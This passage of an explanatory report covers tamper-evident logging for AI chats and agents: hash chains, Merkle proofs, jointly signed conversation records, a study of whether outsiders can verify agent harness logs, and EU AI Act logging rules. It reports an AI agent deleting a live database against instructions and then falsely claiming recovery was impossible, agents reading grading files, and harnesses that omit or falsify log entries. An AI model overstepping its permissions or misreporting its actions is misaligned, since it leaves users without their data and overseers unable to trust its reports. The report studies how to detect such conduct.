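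They also proposed a version with no central service. The document's hash selects other users, effectively at random, and each of them signs the hash with the time. If half of all users were dishonest and 40 had to sign, a forger would need to try about a trillion (2^40) hashes to find one that selected only accomplices.

A simpler precaution is to publish the latest hash where many people will keep a copy. The company Surety has used Haber and Stornetta's ideas since 1995, according to *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (Decentralized Thoughts, 2020). The article includes photographs from 2018 of Haber with Surety's then-current hash printed in The New York Times. To rewrite the chain unnoticed, Surety would have to replace the copies of the newspaper in libraries and people's homes.

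Many timestamps instead depend on trusting the service that issues them. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams et al., 2001) is a standard in which a trusted third party vouches that data existed before a particular time. The EU's qualified timestamps work this way.

A timestamp shows that a document existed by a certain time, but the author may have written it years earlier. Haber and Stornetta noted that there is no such gap if stamping is part of creating the record. Their example was a telephone switch that links each call to the one before. An assistant's server could likewise link each answer to the previous one when sending it.

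Schneier and Kelsey's *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998) describes how to protect a log kept on a computer that an intruder may take over. The computer starts with a secret key that it shares with a trusted machine. It authenticates each log entry with the current key, hashes that key to make the next key, and destroys the old one. Nobody can feasibly reverse the hash, so an intruder who finds the current key can't forge earlier entries. The trusted machine still has the first key, so it can compute all the later ones and check the whole log.

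This method can't protect entries made after the takeover, because the computer will then write whatever the intruder wants. It can reveal deletions but not prevent them. Schneier and Kelsey noted that prevention requires a medium that can't be overwritten, such as a paper printout, and mentioned that Cliff Stoll had attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose. A provider that wants to falsify its own log is in a stronger position than the intruder, because it has controlled the computer from the beginning.

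### Trees and short proofs

A long chain is slow to check. To check an early entry against the last hash, an examiner has to work through every entry in between. If those entries are private messages, the examiner may also have to read far more than the dispute requires.

A Merkle tree avoids both problems. *Verifiable data structures*, from transparency.dev, illustrates one with four records. Software hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs to get two hashes. It hashes those together to get a single hash, the root, which changes if any record changes.

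If the four turns about bromide were the records, the man could prove that turn 3 was among them by providing its text, the hash of turn 4, and the combined hash of turns 1 and 2. An examiner would hash turn 3, combine that hash with the hash of turn 4, combine the result with the hash of turns 1 and 2, and check whether it matched the root. The examiner would not see the text of the other three turns.

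Each level of the tree has half as many hashes as the level below, so a proof for a log of *n* entries needs about log₂ *n* hashes. For a million entries that is 20, because 2^20 is 1,048,576. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so the proof is 20 × 32 = 640 bytes. Doubling the log to two million entries would add one hash to the proof.

In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), Crosby and Wallach applied such trees to logs that keep growing. Proving that a random entry was in a log of 80 million entries could take 800 megabytes of data with a chain, but took 3 kilobytes with their prototype. They also devised a short proof that a new root covers everything an older root covered. An auditor who saved last month's root could use this proof to check that the operator had only added entries since then. Their design also lets an operator delete old entries under agreed rules and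 prove that it deleted nothing else.

Crosby and Wallach stressed that none of this works unless somebody does the checks. An operator that knows nobody will audit an entry can change it without getting caught. Most chatbot users will never check a proof by hand, so their software would have to do it for them.

Certificate Transparency uses Merkle trees in public logs of the certificates that browsers use to check which key belongs to which website. People can search these logs for false certificates. But the IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* acknowledges that a misbehaving log can show different versions of itself to different people. Each version can pass every check on its own, so people have to compare what they received to detect the difference. The standard leaves solutions to other work.

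### What the user and the provider sign

Xing and colleagues argue that a public log would not suit private conversations. VCT therefore builds a separate three-layer structure for each user's account.

| Layer | What the software hashes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | The text, the model's settings, details of any files, the time and the previous pair's hash | A chain |
| Conversation | The last hash of each chain in the conversation | A conversation root |
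| Account | The roots of all the conversations | An account root |

The user and the provider each sign the account root together with the time. If someone later changed one word of an answer, that pair's hash would change, and so would the hashes of any later pairs, the conversation root and the account root. The new account root would not match the signatures. Neither party can sign for the other, so neither could replace the record alone.

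The user's phone or laptop keeps the latest account root it has checked, with both signatures, and doesn't need to store the conversations. When the user asks a question, the provider's server generates the answer, computes the new account root, signs it, and sends it with a Merkle proof. The user's device checks that the server started from the saved root and that the only change is the new question and answer. The device then signs the new root, and the server checks that signature before making the new record final.

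VCT records a question only after the server has returned an answer. If the man had asked whether bromide was making him hallucinate and the server had crashed before answering, VCT would have no record that he asked. The listed fields also don't include stored memories or a deployer's instructions, so a provider would have to add them to seal the full context.

### Regenerated answers, edited questions and deletions

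Chat apps usually let users ask for another answer or edit an earlier question. In VCT, neither action erases anything. If the man had asked the assistant to regenerate its warning in turn 3, the new answer would form a second branch starting from turn 2. The conversation would then have two last hashes, one for each branch, and its root would cover both. An examiner with the whole conversation could see whether he had kept asking until he got the answer he wanted.

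Deleting a conversation removes it from view but leaves a marker in the account tree. The software hashes the old conversation root together with a deletion label and the time, then replaces the old root with the result. VCT has no separate procedure for deleting a single message.

The marker looks like any other hash, but an examiner can recognize it from the old root and the time of deletion, which the provider also keeps. The examiner could see, for example, that the user deleted three conversations on the day a lawyer's letter arrived. But without knowing what the conversations were about, the examiner couldn't tell whether the user was hiding evidence or doing routine cleanup.

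Guessing the text from the old root would be very difficult, because the guess would have to match every answer, time and setting exactly. But anyone with a complete copy could use the root to prove that it matches the conversation the user deleted. This could help a user who exported the conversation before deleting it. It could also hurt someone who thought that deletion had made a leaked copy impossible to confirm.

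A marker also doesn't prove that the text is gone. Xing and colleagues allow the provider to either remove the text or hide it, depending on the law, and the marker is the same in both cases. If OpenAI had been using this system when the court ordered it to preserve deleted chats, users would have seen their conversations marked as deleted while OpenAI still had the text.

### Several devices and split histories

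A user may chat on a phone and a laptop at the same time. In VCT, each device continues from the history it last received, and the server combines the changes when a device asks for an update. If both devices have added to the same conversation, the server keeps the additions as separate branches. Under the rules for combining changes, the same set of changes always gives the same result, so the server cannot choose which messages to keep.

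Deletion has to follow a stricter order. A device can delete a conversation only if it has the latest account root, and the other devices must accept the deletion before they can add anything. Otherwise, the phone could add a question to a conversation that the laptop had just deleted.

Because the devices don't always have the same history, a dishonest provider might try to show them different versions. Suppose the phone's history includes the assistant's dangerous advice, but the provider leaves that conversation out of the history it sends to the laptop. Both versions could carry valid signatures. To catch this, the devices update, pause new chats, and send each other their latest signed account roots over an encrypted connection. Cryptographers call this exchange gossip. If the roots differ, the devices have received different histories.

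The provider might try to hide the split by sending the missing conversation to the laptop later. VCT guards against this by comparing times. Suppose the laptop asks for an update at 10:00 and the newest signed record it receives is from 9:30. That reply amounts to a claim that nothing else had happened by 10:00. If the server later sends a message from 9:45, the laptop rejects it as one the server had held back. A message from 10:05 could be new, so this check doesn't reject it.

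This rule could also cause false alarms. If the phone's and server's clocks disagreed by ten minutes, a message written at 10:05 might be stamped 9:55. A message the server was still processing at 10:00 could have a similar problem.

The procedure Xing and colleagues propose for an outsider to confirm a split also has a weakness. It checks that two account roots are different and that each has valid signatures from both sides. An honest provider routinely produces such roots, because every new message changes the root, so a user could present Monday's and Tuesday's roots as proof of misconduct. Before accepting the claim, an examiner should ask the provider for the signed changes that lead from one root to the other. An honest provider would have them, but one that had split the history could not create them without the user's signature.

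A user with only one device can't use gossip, but could store the account root with a relative or a timestamping service and compare it with the provider's record later.

### Sharing part of a conversation

To share an excerpt, the user selects question-and-answer pairs. The server sends proofs that they belong to the signed account, and the user's device checks them. The server then puts the selected pairs into a new chain, and both sides sign its last hash. A recipient can check the excerpt with the two public keys, even if the user later deletes the original conversation. This is a big improvement on a screenshot or an ordinary share link, because nobody can change, reorder or remove the signed pairs without breaking the seal.

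The new chain has no links to the rest of the conversation. If the man shared turns 1 and 4, a recipient would see the assistant name bromide as a replacement for chloride and then suggest where to buy it. The recipient wouldn't see the warning in turn 3 or any sign that turn 3 existed, and both signatures would still be valid. Xing and colleagues show that a recipient can detect the removal of a pair from a signed excerpt, but this doesn't cover pairs the user never selected.

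One remedy would be to include each pair's position and the conversation's length in the signed excerpt. A recipient who saw turns 1 and 4 of 4 would know to ask for the other two. The user would reveal that there were more messages, but not their contents. A court with the full record could also check any additional turns that OpenAI produced against the signed account root.

### How much time and storage the prototype used

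Xing and colleagues wrote their prototype in Python and ran it on a single computer with an Intel i7 processor. They repeated each measurement 50 times. The timings include the cryptography and changes to the record in memory, but not network delays, running the model, saving to disk or displaying the result.

| Test account | Ordinary update | Combining changes from several devices |
|---|---|---|
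| At most one conversation, very short text | About 0.3 ms | About 0.3 ms |
| 20 conversations, very short text | 1.7–1.8 ms | 4.4 ms |
| 100 conversations, very short text | 6.8–7.4 ms | 18.5 ms |
| 20 conversations, long text | 8.5–9.1 ms | 58.3 ms |

An ordinary update means starting, extending, branching or deleting a conversation. The slowest result was under a tenth of a second, a delay few people would notice while waiting for a chatbot to answer. Delays grow with the size of the account partly because the prototype recomputes hashes that a more efficient program could store. Comparing account roots between two devices took about 0.3 ms in every test because the devices exchange only roots and signatures.

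The hashes and signatures for the account with 20 conversations took up 20,896 bytes. They added 0.9% when the conversations held long text, about 2.3 megabytes in total. When the text was very short, averaging about 41 bytes per pair, they were three times as large as the conversations.

The 0.9% figure depends on unusually long messages. Each question in that test was about 4 kilobytes and each answer about 16 kilobytes, or more than 2,500 words. The GPT-5.4 answers that Pu and colleagues measured averaged 380 words. The seal adds roughly 200 bytes per question and answer, so the overhead for a short question and a 380-word answer would be closer to 8%. That is still small, but the total grows with every signed update, and the test didn't simulate an account used for years.

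The prototype also passed all of its security tests, in which the team altered records, removed pairs from shared excerpts and created split histories. The largest test account had 500 questions and answers. These results show that the program performs the planned checks, but not how it would cope with millions of users or with attackers who looked for mistakes its designers had not thought of.

### Lost keys and missing signatures

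VCT creates the user's signing key from the login password and a secret stored on the user's devices. A new device can get the secret by scanning a QR code on an old one, and the user then types the password. A thief needs both the secret and the password to sign as the user. Xing and colleagues leave lost, stolen and replaced keys out of scope.

A user who loses the only device with the secret can't sign anything new, though other people can still check old signatures. Changing the password, as people do after a security scare, would create a different key. A provider would need a way to connect the new key to the same user, or the record could be interrupted.

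A seal remains valid after the user dies. If Stein-Erik Soelberg's ChatGPT account had used VCT, the estate of Suzanne Adams could have checked the history that OpenAI produced against the last account root he signed. The estate would have wanted to get that root from one of his devices, because OpenAI could have supplied an older one from before the most damaging conversations. The estate couldn't have created a signed excerpt without his key.

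A thief with the secret and the password could sign conversations that the user never had. A user who regrets a real conversation could also blame it on a thief. A trusted timestamp can prove that a signature was made before the user reported the theft, which is one use that Adams et al. intended. It can't show who was using the key before the report.

Users may also refuse to sign. The man could read the assistant's warning and then disconnect before his device signed the new account root, so the jointly signed record would stop just before the warning. The provider would still have its own signed copy of the missing turn, but that copy would be little better as evidence than an ordinary log. The provider could refuse to continue until he signed, but this would put pressure on him only if he wanted to ask something else.

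A provider could also show an answer and then withhold its signature. Many assistants display words as the model produces them, so a user could read a whole answer before the server signed anything. VCT has no procedure for determining which side caused a signature to be missing. The user's device could at least sign the question before the model starts to answer, so the provider would have proof of what the user asked.

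VCT also relies on the user's device to sign only after making all the checks. The app on the device often comes from the provider, and a dishonest provider could supply one that skips the checks or sends the provider a copy of the user's key. The user's signature would be more convincing if independent software made it, or if outside experts could inspect the app.

Even if both keys are safe, the user and provider could together rewrite the account and sign it again. This would matter most to outsiders such as Mark Walters, whose defamation claim depended on a conversation between ChatGPT and Frederick Riehl. Xing and colleagues don't cover such collusion. They write that the account root and signatures are "publicly anchored" but don't explain where or how. If a third party had received the root on the day of the conversation, a rewritten account would not match it.

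### Putting the hash on a public blockchain

A public blockchain can serve as that third party. Many independent computers keep copies of its records, which makes it very hard for one company to change an old entry. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) use one in *Agent Flight Recorder* to protect the logs of AI agents, which are assistants that carry out long series of actions with tools. For each batch of 100 events, their system builds a Merkle tree and puts one 32-byte hash on the blockchain. Each hash also depends on the one before, so a missing batch would leave a gap. From 100 transactions on a test network, they estimate that this costs $2.30 per 100,000 events.

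Bindschaedler and colleagues don't recommend a blockchain for every log. If the parties have agreed in advance on an auditor, a timestamping service or a shared log may be cheaper and simpler. A blockchain is more useful when two organizations have a dispute and hadn't already chosen anyone they both trust. They would still need to store the events elsewhere. The system encrypts each event with a separate key, so an operator can let an auditor read three events out of a thousand without revealing the rest. Its designers explicitly don't promise that every event will reach the recorder.

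A blockchain can't show that a record was accurate when it was logged. Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, a position paper with no experiments, points out that a compromised logging system could suppress the real message and put the hash of a harmless substitute on the blockchain. The entry would prove only that the substitute existed when its hash was logged and had not changed since. Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026), in *NovaFabric*, combines a signature, a trusted timestamp and a Merkle log instead of using a blockchain, and acknowledges that whoever holds the signing key can still seal a false record that later checks won't detect. The next section describes an experiment on whether outside records can reveal such a falsehood.

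*NovaFabric* also includes a signed record of redactions, which shows that someone removed a secret but doesn't reveal the secret. A similar signed record could have helped in the Times case, where OpenAI's software made billions of redactions. It would have shown where the software removed text and under which rule, though not whether the rule was sensible.

A chatbot provider could combine the roots of a billion accounts into one Merkle tree and publish a single hash each day, on a blockchain or in a newspaper, instead of paying for a blockchain entry for every user. A user would need about 30 hashes, or 960 bytes, to prove that their account was in the tree. If the user and the provider later rewrote that day's conversations together, the new account root would be inconsistent with the published hash.

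## An experiment on who can check an agent's record

A seal can't show that a log's contents were true to begin with. This is a bigger problem for an AI agent than for a chatbot that only answers questions, because an agent's messages include claims about what it has done.

### An agent that deleted a database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people building software businesses, was making an app with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs software from plain-language instructions. After nine days, according to SaaStr, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and nearly as many companies. Lemkin had repeatedly told it not to change anything.

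The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier saved state, was impossible. The next day he posted that the rollback had worked, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs galore* (2025). The Stack pointed out that Replit's introductory guide already said rollbacks covered database changes. SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation, so it may have been guessing.

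A perfect log of the conversation would contain both the agent's true admission that it had deleted the data and its false claims that nobody could recover it, and a reader would need outside evidence to tell which to believe. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted live data, according to Fortune (2025), and the restored database disproved the claims that recovery was impossible. The agent also said that it had "panicked" when its database queries came back empty. No outside evidence supports this, and a language model can produce a plausible motive whatever the real cause was. SaaStr still repeats that explanation in its account of what went wrong.

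Lemkin later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent when it said it had deleted the database, because he would have found it was wrong. Masad had confirmed the deletion, so Lemkin may have meant that the agent was wrong to claim the data was permanently lost.

### Sixteen harnesses and a hash chain

An agent consists of a language model and a harness, the program that passes messages to the model, carries out the actions it requests and usually writes the log. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies whether someone who was not present can check such a log. The title loosely refers to the courtroom hearsay rule, since a log with only one writer resembles a party's own account of its conduct.

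The team first examined the source code of 16 harnesses and found that none kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the harness. Thirteen had nothing similar, and three had a log to which the harness only added entries. One of those three also computed a checksum, a simple kind of fingerprint, over its own log.

A language model did most of this work and had to quote the code behind each verdict. A model from another company agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts, and human reviewers checked only the disputed one. The audit left out products whose source code is private, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, so some commercial harnesses may do better.

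The easiest improvement would be for a harness to link its log entries in a hash chain. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to aider, a coding harness, and then made aider write false logs. In 14 runs aider left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a claim the model never made, that all the tests had passed. The hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs because nobody had changed the logs after aider wrote them.

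### Calls that disappeared without anyone tampering

The main experiment tested five harnesses on 14 programming tasks. Eight tasks recreated failures from real software, such as a "dry run" option that should only preview changes but makes them anyway. The other six came from a standard collection of bugs in open-source projects. All five harnesses ran each task twice with Claude Sonnet 5 and twice with DeepSeek V4 Pro, for 140 runs per model. Three of them also ran each task twice with GPT-5.5, for another 84 runs.

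Separate software also recorded every run, and its records revealed a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call (a request to run a command or edit a file) at a time. When GPT-5.5 sent several at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply and prompted the model for a single call, but logged neither the reply nor the rejection. It also rejected replies in which a call contained a setting it did not accept, and again logged neither the reply nor the rejection. Calls were missing from the logs of 19 of SWE-agent's 28 runs with GPT-5.5. In total, the logs lacked 37 of the 412 calls the model had made, or 9%.

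SWE-agent had rejected nearly all of these calls, so the log was mostly missing actions the model attempted but did not carry out. Those omissions could still matter in a dispute. If the model had tried to delete a database and SWE-agent had rejected the command, the log might have contained no record of the attempt.

The team found that 33 of 365 unaltered logs would mislead a reader. SWE-agent wrote 31 of them, so the result may reflect that program's design more than a general problem with harnesses. But a reader with only the logs could not have told which ones were misleading.

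### What readers noticed

Three models (Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro) and a group of volunteers read the logs. Each log came with two documents that the harness had not written: the output of a test that failed before the run, and a list of the changes made to the code by the end of the run.

The logs helped identify what had been wrong with the software. Claude named the fault in 91% of the runs it read, DeepSeek in 81% and Gemini in 74%. With only the final code, none of them exceeded 17%. Part of the improvement came from the two extra documents, which on their own let Claude name the fault in 64% of runs. Five volunteers each read one log per task, and their majority answer was right for 11 of the 14 faults.

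The models were worse at judging how well the evidence supported their answers. They had to quote the passages they relied on and label those that rested on more than the agent's own words. Gemini gave this label to 96% of its quotations, but only 41% qualified under a fixed rule. The figures were 94% and 48% for DeepSeek, and 87% and 69% for Claude. The rule was generous, because it counted tool output as support even though the harness itself had saved that output. Only 16% to 22% of the quotations came from the two documents written outside the harness.

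To test whether readers could spot tampering, the team copied 115 logs and removed, changed or added one message in each copy. They refined these edits until Claude, shown an original and its altered copy side by side, picked the altered one only 57.5% of the time, which is not clearly better than guessing. Readers then saw one log at a time and judged whether someone had altered it.

| Reader | Altered logs flagged | Clean logs flagged |
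|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Volunteers, majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but only by flagging a large share of all logs, which would make it nearly useless if tampering is rare. At these rates, if 10 logs out of 1,000 were altered, Claude would flag about 5 of them along with some 50 clean logs, while Gemini would flag 8 or 9 along with more than 400 clean ones. Claude therefore did best overall, though it missed half of the alterations.

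Readers also struggled with the logs that aider had falsified as it ran. When asked directly whether a log was faithful, Claude doubted 7 of the 14 logs in which aider had left out a reply, but also 5 of 13 faithful logs. DeepSeek doubted 8 of the same 14 and 11 of 14 faithful ones. Claude objected to the invented claim about passing tests in all 14 logs that contained it. But when the team asked only what had happened in the run, Claude quoted the claim every time as the agent's own report. Most people would probably read a log that way unless they already had a reason to doubt it.

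### Comparing two accounts

Dai and colleagues propose adding a second writer, a party other than the harness, to keep its own account of the same events. A harness has to contact the model to get a reply and use the computer to do anything else, so the team recorded its activity at both points. A proxy, a program through which all messages between the harness and the model had to pass, recorded them in one ledger. A second ledger listed the programs that ran on the computer and the files that changed. The prototype stored both ledgers in one database, linked the entries in hash chains and had a public service timestamp the latest hash.

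Another program then compared the harness's log with the message ledger, checking in both directions. If a message was in the ledger but not in the log, the harness had left it out. If a message was in the log but not in the ledger, someone had invented it or changed its wording. This second comparison is the study's "reverse check". In aider's falsified logs, for example, the last entry was the claim that all the tests had passed, but the ledger ended with the model's real reply. The two comparisons exposed all 28 false logs that had passed the hash-chain check.

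Giving the model readers the ledger along with the log did not help them name the fault. The team used the comparison program to find alterations, and did not test whether the ledger would have helped the model readers find them.

The program can't flag every difference, because a harness legitimately writes some text of its own, such as error messages. Each log format therefore needs a short list of exceptions. If an exception is missing, the program flags accurate logs, and exceptions that are too broad can let false entries through.

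The table shows results from two sets of runs. In both, the program read each log without seeing an unaltered copy. For the GPT-5.5 runs, the team also finalized all the rules and exceptions before the first run.

| What the program had to judge | DeepSeek runs | GPT-5.5 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Message removed | 43 of 44 found | 29 of 30 found |
| Message added | 38 of 43 found | 19 of 19 found |
| Message changed | 28 of 28 found | 16 of 17 found |
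| All alterations | 109 of 115 found | 64 of 66 found |
| Clean logs, reverse check | 37 of 115 flagged, later 1 | 0 of 84 flagged |

In the DeepSeek runs, the reverse check flagged almost a third of the clean logs when it used only the exceptions the team had named beforehand. Most of these false alarms occurred because the output of the last command in a run never goes back to the model, so the ledger of messages has no copy of it. After the team added exceptions for this and a few other cases, the reverse check flagged one clean log. But by then the team had read the logs it was testing, so that result is weak evidence of how the program would perform on new ones.

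The GPT-5.5 runs are a fairer test. The reverse check raised no false alarms, and it could still detect mismatches: it flagged every log that the team deliberately paired with the ledger of a different run. The check for omissions flagged 15 clean logs, but correctly, because SWE-agent had dropped calls from them. With no false alarms in 84 logs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3.5%. The team later tested the other two harnesses under the same rules and found 52 of 56 alterations, and the reverse check again raised no false alarms.

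The team asked a model to write false entries that would escape detection. This exposed a gap in the rules, which a small change closed.

The proxy added only about a thousandth of a second to each call. In the GPT-5.5 runs, the ledger had to hold slightly more data than the logs themselves, but the prototype stored it inefficiently and used nearly three times as much space.

### Checking whoever runs the ledger

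The comparison assumes that the operator, the person or company running the second writer, is honest. An operator who wanted to protect the harness could change the ledger to match the harness's log. Dai and colleagues therefore retrieved the model provider's stored copies of all 708 calls in the 84 GPT-5.5 runs. Every copy matched the ledger exactly, and the comparison gave the same results with either the ledger or the provider's copies.

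The operator can't change the provider's copies, but they may not exist. In the later tests of the other two harnesses, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls, though all of those matched. The team had collected the original 708 copies within a day. Someone who begins a dispute months later may find that the provider has deleted its copies.

### When the harness misinforms the model too

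A ledger of messages can't expose a harness that gives the model false information and logs the same thing. The team built such a harness for 14 more runs. Whenever the task's main test failed, the harness sent the model a passing result and logged the same result. The ledger also contained the false result, because the model had received it.

The ledger of programs and files exposed the deception. When a program finishes, it returns an exit code, which is normally zero for success and another number for failure. The computer had recorded a failure code for the test, while the harness's log showed a pass. Comparing the two records revealed the mismatch in all 11 runs with a failed test to misreport, and it raised no alarm in 14 ordinary runs.

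The ledger of programs would not be enough by itself either. It doesn't contain the model's words, so it could not show that a harness had invented a reply. An exit code also shows only that a test failed, not what the test program printed.

Recording activity on the computer can also show what a logged command did. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that runs a helper script, which reads the user's secret keys and uploads them. The log would contain the command that started the script, but not the files it read or the server it contacted. The paper's system records these by monitoring the requests that the agent and every program it starts make to the operating system.

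The experiment covered 77 tasks, each run three times. In 18% of the tasks where all three runs passed the final tests, the agent had done something unrelated to the task, and in 7% it had read the files used to grade it. In Lemkin's case, a similar record of the commands that reached the database would have shown the deletion and when it happened, whatever the agent said about it.

### From coding tasks to chats

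The results in *Hearsay* come from 14 coding tasks that lasted at most seven minutes each. One team operated all the equipment and wrote both the alterations and the rules for finding them. The 84 GPT-5.5 runs repeat each task many times, so they are less varied than 84 separate tasks would be. An agent that works for several days, or passes work to other agents, would produce longer logs with more kinds of entry, and each new kind might need its own exceptions.

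The study also didn't test consumer chats, where people tend to argue about different facts. The important events in a coding task are commands and file changes, but in the bromide case they are what the man typed and what appeared on his screen, and neither ledger would establish either one. The reverse check doesn't examine prompts, because the harness writes them and the study had no independent record of what the user entered. If a chat app had changed "Can I eat it?" to "Can I clean with it?" before contacting the model, the log and the ledger would both contain the wrong question. They would also match if the model sent a warning that the app failed to display.

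Another difference is where the harness runs. Someone who uses a coding agent on their own computer can install a proxy and block other connections, as the team did for the GPT-5.5 runs. A ChatGPT user can't do this because the harness runs on OpenAI's servers.

### Who could be the second writer for an ordinary assistant

A second writer needs a source of information that the harness doesn't control. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) describes two ways of connecting a recorder to an agent. The harness can report each event to the recorder, or the recorder can sit between the harness and the model or tools, as a proxy. In the first case, a harness that left a message out of its log could also leave it out of its reports. A proxy avoids this weakness but records only what passes through it.

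For a chatbot on an airline's website, the obvious candidate to keep a second copy of the messages is the company that provides the model. The airline runs the harness and the provider receives the messages, so each could keep a copy. The provider's copy would show what the airline's software sent to the model and what the model returned, but not whether the website displayed the whole answer. A customer might not regard the provider as fully independent, because the two companies do business together. The provider would also have to keep its copy for longer than the usual 30 days.

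When someone uses ChatGPT directly, OpenAI provides the model, runs the harness and stores the log, so every copy of the record comes from one party. The user's own device is a better place to make a record. It can capture what the user typed and what appeared on the screen, the two facts missing from the ledgers in *Hearsay*. The recording software should come from someone other than OpenAI, such as the maker of the browser. The user could still edit the recording without being detected, unless a service had timestamped its hash when it was made. If the user and the provider each kept a copy, as in the Walters case, either could challenge a false copy.

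A notary service could reduce the need to trust the user. *VET Your Agent* (2025) tests one that takes part in the encrypted connection to a model provider. The notary doesn't read what the provider sends, but can later help prove what it was. The provider doesn't have to change its systems. In one test, a call took 2.93 seconds with the notary and 0.90 seconds without it. Many people would find that delay annoying in casual conversation, but might accept it for medical or financial advice. The notary can't show what the user saw on the screen.

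When an assistant acts for someone, the services it uses, such as a bank or an airline, can keep independent records. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes linking these records to the assistant's log, though nobody has fully built the system. Software on the user's device, separate from the agent, would sign and log each request to an outside service. It would also log the requests it refused, preserving the kind of attempt that SWE-agent dropped. The service would receive the latest hash in the log's chain with each approved request, so if someone later rewrote the log, it would no longer match the hashes held by the bank and the airline.

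Numbering entries can help expose missing ones. In *HANSARD* (2026), independent recorders number the messages on each channel they monitor, so an auditor who finds entries 41 and 43 knows to ask for 42. This doesn't work for a channel that nobody monitors. Ganesan's design has a similar limit when an agent edits a file on the user's computer, because no outside service takes part. The log would label such an edit as reported by the harness.

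## What laws and draft standards require

Nobody has to adopt the recorders and notaries described in the previous section. The main law that requires companies to log what AI systems do is the EU's AI Act of 2024. Its logging duties don't apply yet, and they won't cover most ordinary chatbot conversations.

### The AI Act's logging duties

The Act reserves its strictest rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Under Article 12, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 12*, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help identify risks and major changes, and let the provider and the deployer monitor how the system works.

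Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose. The minimum is six months unless other EU or national law provides otherwise, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 19*. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers, again only for the logs they control. An employer whose hiring assistant runs on another company's servers may control very few of its logs, so someone who challenges a rejection may need logs from both companies.

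A six-month retention period for logs can be too short. OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's first account about eight months before the attack, so a company that kept its logs for only six months could have deleted that account's chats before the attack happened.

The Act also leaves most of the log's contents to the provider. Article 12 sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as software that looks for known faces in a crowd. Those logs must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match, and who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the article does not expressly require the log to contain anyone's words. A hiring assistant's log might record that the assistant rejected an applicant at 10:02 but omit the interview that led to the rejection.

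Some providers may log more than the law requires. The German appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* recommends logging each time a model produces an output, partly to identify inputs that cause unwanted behaviour. Following this engineering advice would often mean keeping the input.

Articles 12 and 19 of the EU AI Act do not mention hashes, signatures or any other way to detect changes to a log. The Act's general cybersecurity requirements might lead a provider to protect its logs, but they do not specify how.

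The logging articles also don't give users a right to a copy of the logs. Regulators can request a provider's logs. People affected by a high-risk system can complain to a regulator and, for some decisions, obtain an explanation, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*. That explanation might cover why an employer rejected them, but it would not be a transcript. Users can separately use the GDPR to request their personal data, which should include at least the messages they typed, if the company still has them.

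### Why most chat assistants are not high-risk

A system can be high-risk because of its use or because it is part of a regulated product. Annex III of the Act lists the uses, which include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Annex I lists the products, which include medical devices and machinery.

The classification depends largely on the system's intended purpose. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that this means the use the provider specifies in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. OpenAI's terms against using its services for diagnosis or treatment help keep ChatGPT from counting as a medical device. A company that advertised its assistant as a diagnostic tool would find it harder to argue that the assistant is not a medical device. Hiring software built on the same model as ChatGPT could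 be high-risk even if ChatGPT is not.

An airline's chatbot that answers questions about fares is not on the Annex III list either. The introductory note to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* puts chatbots in a separate category with transparency duties, which mainly require companies to make clear to people that they are dealing with an AI.

A 2026 amendment called the Digital Omnibus also narrowed the rules for AI inside products. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a system meant solely to assist users does not perform a safety function. A voice assistant that only explains a machine's controls would therefore not be high-risk merely because the machine is dangerous. According to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, the European Commission has published draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems. These may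 help with borderline products.

The Omnibus also postponed the logging duties. They will now start on 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*). One reason the EU gave was that the technical standards meant to help companies comply were late.

### When a company withholds evidence

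The EU's revised Product Liability Directive may be more useful to someone harmed by a chatbot. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and a claimant does not have to prove that the maker was careless. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date.

Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and consider the protection of trade secrets. The defendant can also ask for evidence from the claimant. If the defendant fails to disclose what the court orders, Article 10 requires the court to presume the product was defective, though the defendant can try to prove otherwise.

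Suppose the man with bromism had lived in the EU and sued under these rules. His hospital records and a receipt for sodium bromide might make his claim plausible. If OpenAI had the chat but refused to produce it, the court would presume that ChatGPT was defective. This presumption would not require proof that OpenAI meant to hide anything, unlike the harshest measures under the US rule on lost electronic evidence. He would normally still have to show that the defect caused his illness.

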